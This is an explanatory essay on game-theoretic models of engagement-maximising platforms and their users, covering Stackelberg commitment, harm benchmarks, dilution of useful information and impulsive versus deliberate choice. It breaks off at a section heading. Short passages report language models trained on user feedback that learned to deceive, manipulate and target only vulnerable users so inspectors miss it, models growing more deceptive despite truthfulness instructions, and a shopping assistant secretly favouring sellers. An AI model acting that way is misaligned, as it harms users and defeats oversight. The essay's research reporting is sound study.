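# Conflicts of interest between a platform's optimiser and its users: the game theory

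## The game between a platform and its users

Video feeds, search engines, online shops and chatbots often run on systems that learn from their users. Such a system chooses what to show a user, records what she does next, and adjusts its later choices to increase a measured quantity, such as minutes watched, clicks, purchases or messages sent. The company earns more when that quantity rises, but the quantity only partly reflects the user's own goals. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, can be used to work out what the platform will show, how the user will respond, how much she loses as a result, and what would have to change for her to lose less.

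The models have two players, the optimiser and the user. The optimiser is the platform together with its learning system, and it picks actions to raise a reward that depends on the user's choices. Treating a company and its software as one player is a simplification, since engineers, advertisers and shareholders can want different things. Engagement is the measured behaviour that the optimiser is rewarded for, and user welfare is how well the user does by her own considered interests. Models define welfare differently, and the definition can greatly affect the results.

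### Choices, payoffs and strategies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the difference between an ordinary decision and a game by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with trying to kick a person down it. The rock's kicker has to consider only its mass and the slope, while the person's kicker has to consider what that person expects and how he will react. A viewer switching between fixed television channels faces an ordinary decision, but a viewer scrolling a feed is closer to playing a game, because what comes next depends on what she has just done, and what she should do may depend on what comes next.

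*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) gives a general model of this game. In each round, the platform makes a proposition, such as a recommendation, and the user responds with a behaviour, such as watching or skipping. Each side then receives a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that side. Both payoffs depend on the proposition and the response. The model also fits a hiring platform, where the user is an employer, the propositions are scored candidates, and the behaviour is whom the employer interviews and hires.

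A strategy in such a game is a complete rule for choosing moves. The user's strategy specifies how she would respond to every possible proposition, and the platform's strategy turns its current picture of her into the next proposition. In the model of Cen and colleagues, that picture is a set of weights on candidate models of the user. The platform revises the weights by Bayes' rule, so a candidate gains weight if it made her latest behaviour more probable than its rivals did. A user can judge each proposition on its own merits, or she can be strategic and choose partly to influence how the optimiser reacts later, for instance by skipping a video she would enjoy to avoid getting twenty more like it.

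### Two items and an exit

Suppose the optimiser has two items to show. Item A keeps the user for 30 minutes and is worth 3 to her. Item B keeps her for 10 minutes and is worth 4. She can also leave, which is worth 0. These values already account for the time she spends. The optimiser's payoff is the number of minutes she stays. For example, B might be the answer she came for and A an entertaining detour on the way to it.

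| Outcome | Optimiser's payoff (minutes) | User's payoff (welfare) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser shows A, user stays | 30 | 3 |
| Optimiser shows B, user stays | 10 | 4 |
| User leaves | 0 | 0 |

The optimiser moves first and the user sees the item before she decides, so we solve the game backwards, starting with her decision. A player's best response is the choice that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other players do. The user's best response is to stay whichever item she sees, since staying gives her 3 with A and 4 with B, while leaving gives her 0. The optimiser can predict this, so it compares the 30 minutes it would get from A with the 10 from B. It shows A, and the user gets 3.

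This is an equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by changing only her own strategy. Nobody has lied to the user or trapped her, and she has made no mistake. She is better off than if she had left. But an equally capable system that maximised her welfare would have shown B and given her 4, which is the aligned benchmark. She gets 1 less than that, while the optimiser gains 20 minutes.

The game has a second equilibrium, in which the user adopts the rule "stay for B, leave if I see A". The optimiser's best response to that rule is to show B, and the user then gets 4 and has no reason to change her rule. But if the optimiser showed A anyway, leaving would lower her payoff by 3, so she would stay. An optimiser that foresees this can ignore her threat to leave. In games with an order of moves, game theorists therefore require each player's rule to be a best response at every point the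 game could reach, including points it never does reach. They call an equilibrium that meets this requirement subgame perfect, and here only the equilibrium with A does. If the user could make her threat believable, perhaps because she meets the same optimiser every day, she might steer it towards B.

The pattern, though not the numbers, comes from *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025). In that paper, one item tempts all users to engage for longer, while a second item is more rewarding for some of them. If those users always engage, the algorithm has no incentive to show them the second item. Shirali gives the example of a person who opens a music service at work wanting something calm, but who also loves a singer whose songs hold her attention and distract her. Another example is a chatbot that charges by use. A student may gain from a long conversation,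 as the platform does, but an engineer who wants a quick answer is in the A/B game.

### The advantage of moving first

In the A/B game, the optimiser moves first only in the sense that the item appears before the user reacts. A Stackelberg game has a stronger form of moving first, in which one side, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and chooses its best response. The game is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which one firm sets its output before the others.

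*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game to show the value of commitment. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both sides choose at the same time, the leader does better with Up whatever the follower does. The follower can see that and plays Left, so each gets 1. If the leader instead commits to Down before the follower moves, the follower's best response is Right, and the leader gets 2. The leader can do even better by committing to a mixed strategy, which chooses between Up and Down at random with set probabilities. If it plays Down with probability 0.51 and Up with probability 0.49, the follower still does best with Right, averaging 0.51 rather than the 0.49 it would get from Left, and the leader averages 2.49. The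 leader can approach 2.5 by moving the probabilities closer to even. The follower then averages about 0.5, compared with 1 in the game without commitment.

The commitment has to be binding, and the follower has to see it. An announcement alone has no effect here, because the leader would gain by switching back to Up once the follower has chosen Right, and a follower who expects the switch will play Left.

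The Stackelberg value is the most a leader can earn by committing to one fixed strategy against a best-responding follower. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, define it for a game between an "optimizer" and a "learner". In their notation it is the maximum of u_O(α, b), where u_O is the optimiser's payoff, α is any mixed strategy of the optimiser, and b must be a best response to α. The value is never lower than the leader's payoff in an ordinary equilibrium, because the leader could commit to its equilibrium strategy and, if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, do at least as well. Deng and colleagues also note that the two are equal when the players' payoffs always add up to the same constant, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. The platform and the user are not in that position, because both prefer A or B to her leaving.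 This overlap of interests lets the platform gain from commitment.

Commitment doesn't help the optimiser in the A/B game as it stands, because the user stays for A anyway and the Stackelberg value is still 30 minutes. It does help if A is worth −4 to her (half an hour's scrolling puts her in a bad mood for an hour) and she must decide whether to open the app before she knows what it will show, then accept whatever it shows. Without commitment, the optimiser would show A to anyone who opened the app. She would foresee this and stay away, so both sides would get 0. If the optimiser can commit to showing A with probability p, she expects 4 − 8p and opens the app as long as p is no more than one half. The optimiser sets p at one half and averages 20 minutes, which is its Stackelberg value. She still averages 0, so the optimiser keeps the whole gain from commitment.

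How far real platforms can commit to a rule is debatable. Cen and colleagues assume that users know the platform's rule perfectly, and admit that this is a strong assumption. A recommendation algorithm behaves in broadly the same way over very many sessions, so users can learn how it behaves without reading its code, but the company can also change it overnight. In some models, commitment hardly matters. Hébert and Zhong (2022), in *Engagement Maximization*, find that their platform does equally well without the power to commit. The platform is also not always the leader. In Shirali's model, users lead and the algorithm follows, and *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) ties the order of play to how quickly each side adapts to the other.

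### Two meanings of "principal"

Much of this literature speaks of a principal and an agent, and the words change sides from one paper to the next.

In law and in ordinary speech, an agent acts for someone else, called the principal. The economist Stephen Ross kept this meaning in *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), where the agent acts for the principal as an employee does for an employer. Ross's principal also moves first. She sets a fee schedule, a rule that ties the agent's pay to results, and she chooses it by predicting which act the agent will choose under each possible schedule. The fee also has to be good enough for the agent to accept the job. The principal is therefore both the person the work is meant to benefit and the person who commits first, so one term covers both roles.

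Later theorists kept the order of moves but dropped the requirement that the agent perform a service for the principal. In *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023), the principal is the side that first commits to a policy, and the agent is the side that best-responds. In one of its examples, the principal decides what evidence will come to light in order to get as many drugs as possible approved, and the agent is the person who approves them. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, fit contracts, persuasion and Stackelberg games into a single model on this basis. Hébert and Zhong accordingly call the platform the principal and the user the agent.

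Legal scholars and many writers on AI assistants reverse these roles, treating the user as the principal to whom the assistant owes loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a shopping assistant whose platform has told it to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. The user gets her item within the limits she set, and nothing looks wrong. Yet the assistant works partly for the company that deployed it, which a human agent's duty of loyalty would forbid. As in the A/B game, the user gets 3 and never learns that 4 was available.

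*The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) goes further and argues that no model can be both a user's trusted agent and a system for maximising platform profit. That seems too strong as a general claim, because the same action serves both the platform and the student who benefits from the long conversation. The claim holds where the user and the platform rank actions differently, and a platform with many users will usually have some users of each kind. Giving users their own assistants would not by itself resolve the conflict, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee an AI agent's loyalty to its principal, as *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) concedes while arguing for such assistants.

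The ambiguity of "principal" can mislead a careless reader. "The principal captures the whole surplus" means that the user gets none of it in an economics paper, but all of it in a legal one. The terms "optimiser" and "user" avoid this problem because they identify the parties without implying who serves whom or who moves first.

### Worse off than what?

In the equilibrium of the original A/B game, the user is 3 better off than if she left the platform, but 1 worse off than in the aligned benchmark. A claim that platforms harm or benefit their users therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the comparison.

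The variants of the example give three degrees of harm. The user's outside option, which is what she gets if she does not use the platform, is 0 here.

| Case | User gets | Against the aligned benchmark (4) | Against the outside option (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worth 3, and she knows it | 3 | −1 | +3 |
| A is worth −4, and the optimiser commits to an even mix of A and B | 0 on average | −4 | 0 |
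| A is worth −4, and she believes it is worth 3 | −4 | −8 | −4 |

In the top row the user does worse than the aligned benchmark but is still better off by 3 than she would be without the service. In the middle row she does no better than the outside option, so she can use the platform heavily and gain nothing on balance. In the bottom row she does worse than the outside option and would benefit from abstaining.

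A user who understands her situation and can leave at will would leave if she expected to do worse than her outside option. A model that puts her below that option, as in the bottom row, therefore has to explain why she stays. In the table she is naive, meaning that she misjudges the optimiser's aims or the platform's effect on her. Impulse can also keep her there. Or the platform may have made the outside option worse. If all her friends have moved their conversations to an app, staying off it is worse than it was before the app existed. She may then be at least as well off as she would be if she left now, but worse off than if the app had never existed, which is a separate benchmark.

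Formal definitions of harm by philosophers and computer scientists also depend on the choice of a default. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures harm as the shortfall from what the person would have received under some default action. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) requires that the outcome fall below a default level of utility, but takes that level as given and treats choosing it as a separate, harder problem. The user who gets 3 has been harmed if the default is 4, but not if it is 0.

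*Quantifying Harm* (2022) measures harm from the actual outcome up to the default or the alternative outcome, whichever is lower. In its example, custom calls for a tip worth 0.2 to a waiter, but the most he could have received was 0.05. A customer who leaves him 0.01 has therefore harmed him by 0.04 rather than 0.19. The aligned benchmark has a similar restriction, since it refers to an *equally capable* system. Comparing a feed with an imaginary perfect one would blame the optimiser for failing to do things no system can do. Comparing it with a much cruder one would understate the harm. If a plain list of the newest posts would give the user 2, a clever feed that shows her A seems to benefit her, and the comparison misses the 1 it withholds.

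Published results need the same care. In an example from Hébert and Zhong, a user must pick one of two actions. She gains 1 if she picks the right one and loses 1 if she doesn't, and every moment she spends gathering information first reduces her payoff. If she could choose the information herself, subject to the same limit on how fast she can absorb it, she would end up with about 0.24. If she guessed at once, she would expect 0. A platform that maximises her attention also leaves her with 0, so she is about 0.24 worse off than if she chose the information herself, but no worse off than if she guessed. Readers who see only that engagement maximisation "minimises" her welfare may picture the bottom row of the table, but the result belongs in the middle row.

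### What a learning system adds

Conflicts of interest between sellers and buyers are much older than software. A grocer who puts the expensive jam at eye level is playing a version of the A/B game. His version differs in that every customer walks past the same shelf, he knows why he put the jam there, and he has only a rough idea of what each customer wants.

A learning system can treat each user differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to win approval, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify them and behave properly with everybody else. In the terms of the A/B game, most users get B. An inspector who samples users at random, or who poses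 as a typical one, will mostly see a well-behaved system, and an average over all users will hide a severe loss to a few.

The optimiser also has to infer what people want from what they do. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) distinguishes behaviour from preference and value, and argues that learning from behaviour favours impulse. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and consistent than considered judgements, which makes them easier to predict, so a system rewarded for predicting behaviour will rely on them. What it then shows people shapes the behaviour it learns from next. Lerman calls the resulting mismatch functional rather than intended, because the system is working as designed.

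This creates a second way to reach the same bad outcome. In the A/B game, the optimiser shows A because its payoff is minutes. A company that sincerely wants to maximise user welfare, but has only its logs to go by, will also show A if its system treats minutes as a sign of liking, because the logs record 30 minutes for A and 10 for B. The user loses 1 either way. Better measurement would help the sincere company's users, but not those of a company that already knows B is better for them and prefers the minutes.

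Training can also produce harmful strategies that nobody asked for. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), language models competed for simulated audiences as sellers, election candidates and social media accounts. Training for success raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more. These are relative increases, so the largest may start from a low base, and like the 2024 experiments they involve simulated people. They show that ordinary training can find such strategies, but not how often deployed systems use them. The operator had explicitly told the models to stay truthful but rewarded them for success, and training made them more deceptive. Customers can hold a grocer who cheats to account for deciding to cheat, but here the operator had made no such decision.

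## Holding back useful content so that users stay longer

An optimiser can advance its own objective against a user's interests without deceiving her. If she is looking for information, it can show her only true information and still choose what she sees and how long she waits for it. Economists first studied this power in senders who want their audience to make a particular decision, and later in platforms that only want the audience to stay.

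### Persuasion without lies

Kamenica (2019) lists three ways to influence what people do: change their incentives, make an outcome easier for them to reach, or give them information, which he calls persuasion. In Bayesian persuasion, the audience knows how the sender produces the information and draws the correct conclusions from it, so one might expect the audience to be safe from manipulation.

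*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just decision and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor gets 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run, but has to report the result truthfully.

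If 100 such defendants are tried without an investigation, the judge acquits them all and is right about 70. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions, with no mistakes. The prosecutor does better with a less accurate test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the people it incriminates are guilty, so the judge does no worse by convicting them than by acquitting them. (If the test incriminated 29 innocent people, the judge would strictly prefer to convict.) The prosecutor gets 60 convictions, even though everyone knows that only 30 defendants are guilty.

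The judge convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is right 70 times, as often as with no investigation. Because she can ignore the evidence, she is guaranteed at least 70 correct decisions, but the prosecutor has designed the test to give her no more.

### A user who waits for an answer

A platform funded by advertising usually has no stake in what its users decide, as long as they stay. Hébert and Zhong therefore study an optimiser that earns money from users' attention. If it gives a user the most useful content right away, she may leave before seeing many advertisements, but if she expects to find nothing useful, she won't start using the platform.

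The user in this model makes no mistakes. She knows how the platform chooses its content, she revises her beliefs correctly, and she can leave whenever she likes. The platform knows her preferences perfectly and can send her any true information in any order. But staying takes up her time, and she can absorb information only at a limited speed.

Their two-action example could describe a user deciding which of two laptops to buy. The right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. Both laptops are equally likely to be right, and she loses 2 per unit of time she waits. Most of what the feed shows her is irrelevant to the choice, but at a random moment it shows her a relevant item, such as a thorough review. The item favours one laptop and is right with probability p, which is its precision. She chooses that laptop and leaves.

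A more precise item takes longer to arrive. Hébert and Zhong measure uncertainty by Shannon's entropy, H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is about 0.69 when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The user can reduce her uncertainty by at most 1 per unit of time on average, so an item of precision p takes an average time of at least

T(p) = 0.69 − H(p).

Her overall payoff is what she expects from the choice, minus the cost of the wait:

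U(p) = (2p − 1) − 2T(p).

| What she waits for | Precision | Average wait | Gain from a better choice | Cost of waiting | Overall payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (she guesses) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The item she would choose | 0.731 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| A rarer, more precise item | 0.916 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| The platform's best item | 0.924 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
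| Certainty | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 1.39 | −0.39 |

The second row is the aligned benchmark. Past that point, extra accuracy isn't worth the extra wait to the user. But she would still rather wait for a somewhat rarer item than guess, and the platform can use this. Hébert and Zhong show that the item in the third row takes more than three times as long to arrive and still leaves her slightly better off than guessing, so she waits for it.

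The platform can keep making the item rarer and more precise until U(p) reaches zero, beyond which she would guess and leave. Numerically, this limit is at a precision of about 0.924 and an average wait of about 0.42, nearly four times the wait she would have chosen. The platform in effect treats her as more patient than she is, because someone who lost 0.80 per unit of time by waiting, rather than 2, would choose exactly this item.

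She also leaves better informed than under the aligned benchmark, since she picks the right laptop 92% of the time instead of 73%. A researcher who tested only what users had learned would conclude that the engagement-maximising platform served them better. Hébert and Zhong say that the platform induces "more extreme" beliefs and loosely compare this to the rabbit holes of online video. But in the example, a user who is 92% sure is right 92% of the time. The model explains why people might learn more about a subject than they wanted to, but not how they come to believe things that are false.

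### Why the freedom to quit does not help

The example is one case of a general theorem. When the platform follows an optimal policy, the user's expected payoff equals what she would get by deciding at once, without any information from the platform.

The proof combines two constraints. The user waits only if she expects to gain at least as much from a better decision as she loses by waiting. She also absorbs information at a limited speed, so more information takes more time. If a policy left her with a surplus, the platform could switch to one that gave her a little more information and took a little longer, and she would still accept it. A policy that leaves her a surplus therefore can't be the platform's best, unless the platform already has all the engagement it could want, which Hébert and Zhong rule out by assumption.

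Hébert and Zhong also show how a platform can reach this limit. The platform decides what it wants the user to know when she leaves, then releases that information all at once at a random moment. Until then she learns nothing, and the chance of release is the same at every instant. They call this policy dilution.

Dilution makes the user's right to quit worthless. However long she has waited, her expected remaining wait for the useful item is still 0.42, the same as when she arrived. The value of staying is still 0, the same as the value of leaving. She can't recover the time she has already spent, so it gives her no reason to stay or to leave.

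That 0 is an average over lucky and unlucky users. About three in ten wait longer than half a unit of time, and they end up below the 0 they could have expected from guessing, even if they answer correctly. They may well regret opening the app, although they never made a bad decision. Skipping the filler wouldn't have helped them, because the platform controls when the useful item arrives.

Dilution also explains why the platform does equally well without the power to commit. If the user grew more certain while she waited, she would leave. If she grew less certain, further information would become worth more to her than the wait, and the platform would be tempted to change its plan and make her wait longer. The platform keeps her exactly as uncertain as she was on arrival, so it cannot gain by extending the wait, and she has reason to trust the plan. She would be no better off if the platform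 already knew the answer. It never gains by revealing the answer early, because she would then leave, whereas a prosecutor who discovered that a defendant was guilty would want to reveal it.

Hébert and Zhong first circulated the paper in 2022, and the journal *Theoretical Economics* accepted it in March 2026. The accepted version keeps the theorem. As of December 2026, IDEAS, an index of economics research, listed only one paper by other authors that cites Hébert and Zhong, and no rebuttal. Several related models also leave the user with no surplus, even without a limit on how fast users absorb information, so the result doesn't depend on every detail of the set-up. Hébert and Zhong also extend the model to waiting costs that rise over time, but this requires extra symmetry assumptions. There, the platform shows less precise items as the user becomes more impatient.

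### Must platforms please their users?

In the model, the threat of users leaving does not force the platform to serve them as well as it could. The platform can keep them by matching their outside option, which is 0 here, well short of the aligned benchmark. This holds even though users can leave at any moment without penalty and understand the platform's policy completely. The model is a good test of the common defence that engagement-driven platforms must please their users or lose them, because these conditions favour that defence as much as possible.

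A user's threat to leave helps her only to the extent that she has a good alternative. Suppose a friend could give her advice worth 0.10 for as long as she was undecided. The platform would then have to leave her with 0.10, and the longest average wait it could impose would fall from 0.42 to about 0.33. A rival platform could also provide this alternative if it didn't hold back its own useful content to the same degree.

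When informed and rational people keep using a platform, this shows only that they don't expect to do worse than their outside option, and more minutes can go with less welfare. In the example, users spend almost four times as long on a platform that leaves them with no net gain as on one that gives them a net gain of 0.24. This counters a related argument, that heavy use is evidence of benefit because people wouldn't spend hours on something that did nothing for them. Other models explain heavy use with little benefit by giving users inconsistent preferences, but Hébert and Zhong's model doesn't need that assumption.

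Publishing the platform's algorithm wouldn't help her either, because she already knows how it works. Disclosure might help a naive user who expected the next item to be the useful one, but it could raise her payoff no higher than the value of her outside option.

### What the platform earns money from

How the user loses out depends on what advertisers pay for. We have assumed so far that the platform earns money from all the attention she gives it, as it might if advertisers paid per advertisement shown. Such a platform gives her information only about her own question, apart from filler that teaches her nothing. Information on another subject would occupy her attention equally well, but it would give her no reason to stay. Hébert and Zhong describe the result as "narrow but deep".

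The policy changes if the platform earns money only when the user attends to something irrelevant to her decision, such as an advertisement she clicks on. If uncertainty is measured by entropy, the platform then gives her exactly the useful information she would have chosen, but mixes it with sponsored material she can't separate from it. In the laptop example, she picks the right laptop 73% of the time, as in the aligned benchmark, but her average wait is 0.23 instead of 0.11. Slightly more than half of her attention goes to the advertisements. Her payoff is again 0, the same loss of 0.24 as when the platform gives her too much information about her question.

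If the platform could charge for its information instead, it would provide the item she would choose for herself, because she would pay most for it. It could then charge up to 0.24, and she would still end up with 0. The platform takes the whole surplus in both cases because it is her only source and knows exactly what the information is worth to her. But under advertising, she gives up the surplus as extra waiting, and the platform receives only what advertisers will pay for that time. Hébert and Zhong accept that companies have good reasons to offer free services, which attract far more users than paid ones, but their model doesn't explain that choice.

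They apply the same mathematics to a teacher whose pupil cares only about passing a test. A teacher who values all learning will get the pupil to learn more of the tested material than he would have chosen to, which takes more of his time. Few people would call this exploitation, presumably because they think the pupil undervalues what he learns. Likewise, the laptop buyer has really lost 0.24 only if her payoffs in the model match her considered interests.

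### Where the result breaks down

The platform in the theorem can produce any true signal, but a real platform can show only the content it has, which can leave the user with part of the surplus. Suppose no available item could make the laptop buyer more than 85% sure. An item that made her 85% sure would take 0.27 units of time on average and leave her with a surplus of about 0.16.

The user can also keep some of the benefit if the platform runs out of things to teach her. If each unit of time spent waiting reduced her payoff by 1 instead of 2, she would be willing to wait until she was certain, and her payoff could be as high as 0.31, compared with 0.43 under the aligned benchmark.

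Both exceptions apply only if the platform earns money from the information she absorbs. A platform that earned money from her time could release the same item more slowly until she gained nothing overall. Hébert and Zhong analyse an extreme version, in which the user can absorb any amount of information instantly and the platform maximises the time she spends. With the original waiting cost of 2, an honest answer on arrival would be worth 1 to her. The platform instead makes her wait half a unit of time on average, which leaves her with 0. She loses 1 rather than 0.24, because a user who can learn faster has more to lose when the platform slows her down.

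The most striking exception is a user whose beliefs can move only gradually. Dilution relies on a single item taking the user from 50% to 92% sure. If she learns from many small pieces of evidence instead, she has to pass through 73% before she can reach 92%. At 73%, no further information is worth the wait, even on her own terms, so she chooses a laptop and leaves. The platform can't keep her any longer, and it would lose engagement if she left sooner, so its best policy is also hers and she gets the full 0.24.

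Hébert and Zhong prove this only for questions with two possible answers. With more answers, the platform can keep the user occupied with information that doesn't bring her closer to a decision. A partial limit on jumps in belief has a partial effect. If no single item could move the laptop buyer by more than ten percentage points, the platform could make her at most about 83% sure before she left. The design of content therefore matters a good deal in this model, because users have a natural place to stop when a site spreads its evidence evenly instead of burying a decisive item in filler.

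The theorem also assumes that the platform knows exactly how much the user values information and how much she dislikes waiting. Suppose instead that, in the example, the disutility of waiting is 2 for some users and 3 for others, and that the platform has to send everyone the same steady stream because it can't tell them apart. The item of precision 0.924 would drive the impatient users away. To keep both groups, the platform has to lower the precision to about 0.81, with an average wait of about 0.21. The impatient users then get a surplus of 0, while the patient ones keep about 0.21 of their possible 0.24. The platform earns more by keeping both groups as long as fewer than about 49% of its users are patient. Above that share, it does better to lose the impatient users and take the whole surplus from the rest.

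Private information can thus protect a user even when the right to leave doesn't, although the protection is incomplete. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss study a platform whose viewers and content creators both have private information. The platform's best mix of recommendations still includes items that are not the best for some viewers, because steering attention towards creators encourages them to produce more. Hébert and Zhong describe perfect knowledge of users as a state that platforms aim to reach with unlimited data and computing power. If a learning system can work out from a user's behaviour how patient she is, she loses the protection that her privacy gave her.

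## Optimising engagement when it is a poor measure of what users want

The platform in Hébert and Zhong's model knows exactly what its user wants and withholds it. A platform that infers what a user wants from what she does can also harm her while trying to please her. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of potato chips and refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or was hoping that somebody would move them out of reach.

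### An impulsive side and a deliberate side

Kleinberg and colleagues split the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of her. System 2 is deliberate, looks ahead, and decides whether she opens the app. They measure her welfare by system 2's payoff. In Shirali's later model, she can also use her deliberate side to steer the algorithm.

She watches a stream of items, such as short videos. Three numbers describe the content:

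- Value (v) is what an item is worth to system 2, on average, while she is still interested.
- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Once that interest ends, the rest of the session is worth nothing to it.
- Moreishness (p) is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. If it does, she goes straight on to the next item without asking herself whether to stop.

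Each item also takes time she could have spent elsewhere. We can set the value of that time at 1 per item, so a welfare of 0 means she is as well off as she would be with her outside option.

A session has two phases. System 2's interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of them leaves her v − 1 better off. After that she would like to leave, but she can do so only when an item fails to hook system 1. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her 1. Adding the phases gives

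session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p).

The user's System 2 can work out her expected welfare in advance. If it is negative, she doesn't open the app, and her welfare and session length are both 0. Otherwise, moreishness lengthens her session by exactly as much as it reduces her welfare.

### Two ways to lengthen a session

Suppose each item is worth 2 to her while she is interested.

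| Content | Span | Moreishness | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| Interests her for longer | 0.875 | 0.50 | 9 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| As hard to put down as she will accept | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The first two changes both lengthen the average session from six items to nine. One raises the user's welfare from 4 to 7, and the other cuts it to 1. A platform that compares average session lengths will count them as equal successes.

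If its engineers keep making the content harder to put down, sessions grow until they reach ten items, when she gains nothing from them. If the engineers go any further, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the content with the highest engagement always leaves the user with 0. Hébert and Zhong's user also ends up with 0, for a similar reason, since only her option of staying away limits the platform. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the platform wants to make the user happy. It takes the steady rise in engagement as a sign that it is succeeding, until its heaviest users delete their accounts.

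A moderately moreish feed is better for her than one with no temptation, because things that appeal to impulse are often more enjoyable on reflection too. Suppose span stays at 0.80, but value rises with moreishness, from 2 when moreishness is 0 towards 3 as it approaches 1. Her welfare is 5 with no moreishness, peaks at about 6.5 when moreishness is 0.55, and falls to 0 when moreishness is 0.91 and sessions run to more than 14 items. A platform maximising engagement would make the feed more moreish than is best for her.

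Engagement can be a poor measure of what users want even when impulse plays no part. A course of two good tutorials, worth 5 each to a user, gives her 8 after subtracting 1 for the time each takes. A course that spreads the same subject over ten thin tutorials, worth 1.5 each, gives her only 5 but keeps her five times as long. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it either has higher moreishness or combines a longer span with a lower value.

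The same analysis shows that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. For instance, if moreishness never exceeds 0.1, values stay within 0.05 of 2, and the sessions best for the user are five items long, she loses at most about 0.73 of a possible welfare of roughly 5. Kleinberg and colleagues call such content salad, as opposed to chips. Whether a real platform serves salad or chips is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between science videos and celebrity gossip on the same site.

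In an extension of the model, the user picks her next video from a menu, and system 1 selects the first thumbnail that tempts her. If each thumbnail independently has a 20% chance of tempting her, a menu of five has a 67% chance of including at least one that does. A longer menu gives system 2 more options but makes it less likely that system 2 will make the choice. The menu that maximises engagement therefore tends to be longer than the one that is best for the user, though Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case where it is shorter.

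### Why more data does not settle it

In this model, a platform can't solve the problem by recording more session lengths. Suppose each item is worth 4, and compare content that has a span of 0.8 and a moreishness of 0.5 with content that has those two figures swapped. The original is worth 14 to the user and the swapped version is worth 2. Sessions average six items in both cases, and each possible session length is as likely with one as with the other, because the swap changes only which phase of the session is longer. A well-meaning outsider's browser plug-in would also promote the moreish items if it reordered her feed by her past activity.

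*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023), by the same three authors and the economist Jens Ludwig, generalises the point with an imaginary "smart pantry" that restocks itself with whatever its owner eats. The maker earns money only if she likes the pantry enough to buy another one or recommend it, so nobody gains from her overeating. She can't resist Doritos, so she used to buy only a few small bags. The pantry registers that the bags are empty and orders bigger ones. It has learned what she will eat, but the maker wanted it to learn what she prefers. With more data it would predict her eating more accurately and order still more Doritos. Extra data can even bias the system further towards impulse, because the quick reactions that Lerman warns about make up a disproportionate share of what high-volume systems record.

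Kleinberg et al. find support for this in a 2022 audit of Facebook. The main feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of a different race (in the United States) or religion (in India), even after the auditors allowed for how much the content interested the user. In surveys, the same users said they valued posts from both groups of friends about equally. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, which people use more deliberately, did not show the pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure increased the bias. The comparison between the two tools suggests that haste matters, but the laboratory experiment is better evidence because the tools differ in more ways than how fast people click.

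Asking a few users how many items they had wanted to watch lets a platform estimate moreishness, which it cannot do from engagement logs alone, however large. Suppose the user in the third row of the table says she had wanted to watch five items, and the log shows nine. The gap of four equals p/(1 − p), where p is moreishness, so p is 0.8. Field studies of regretted use try to measure this gap on real platforms. Minimising the gap would be a poor objective, because it would be zero for a user who never opened the app. The gap is more useful for finding out which kinds of content make engagement misleading, so that designers can build recommenders that weigh estimated utility instead.

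Behaviour outside the session helps too. The content has probably become more moreish if sessions get longer while fewer people visit, or if many users leave as soon as a break reminder interrupts them, since the reminder gives system 2 a chance to act. But these inferences each depend on a theory of what the behaviour means, and Kleinberg et al. admit that psychological theories mostly predict the direction of an effect, while an algorithm needs its size.

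### Misreading why people watch

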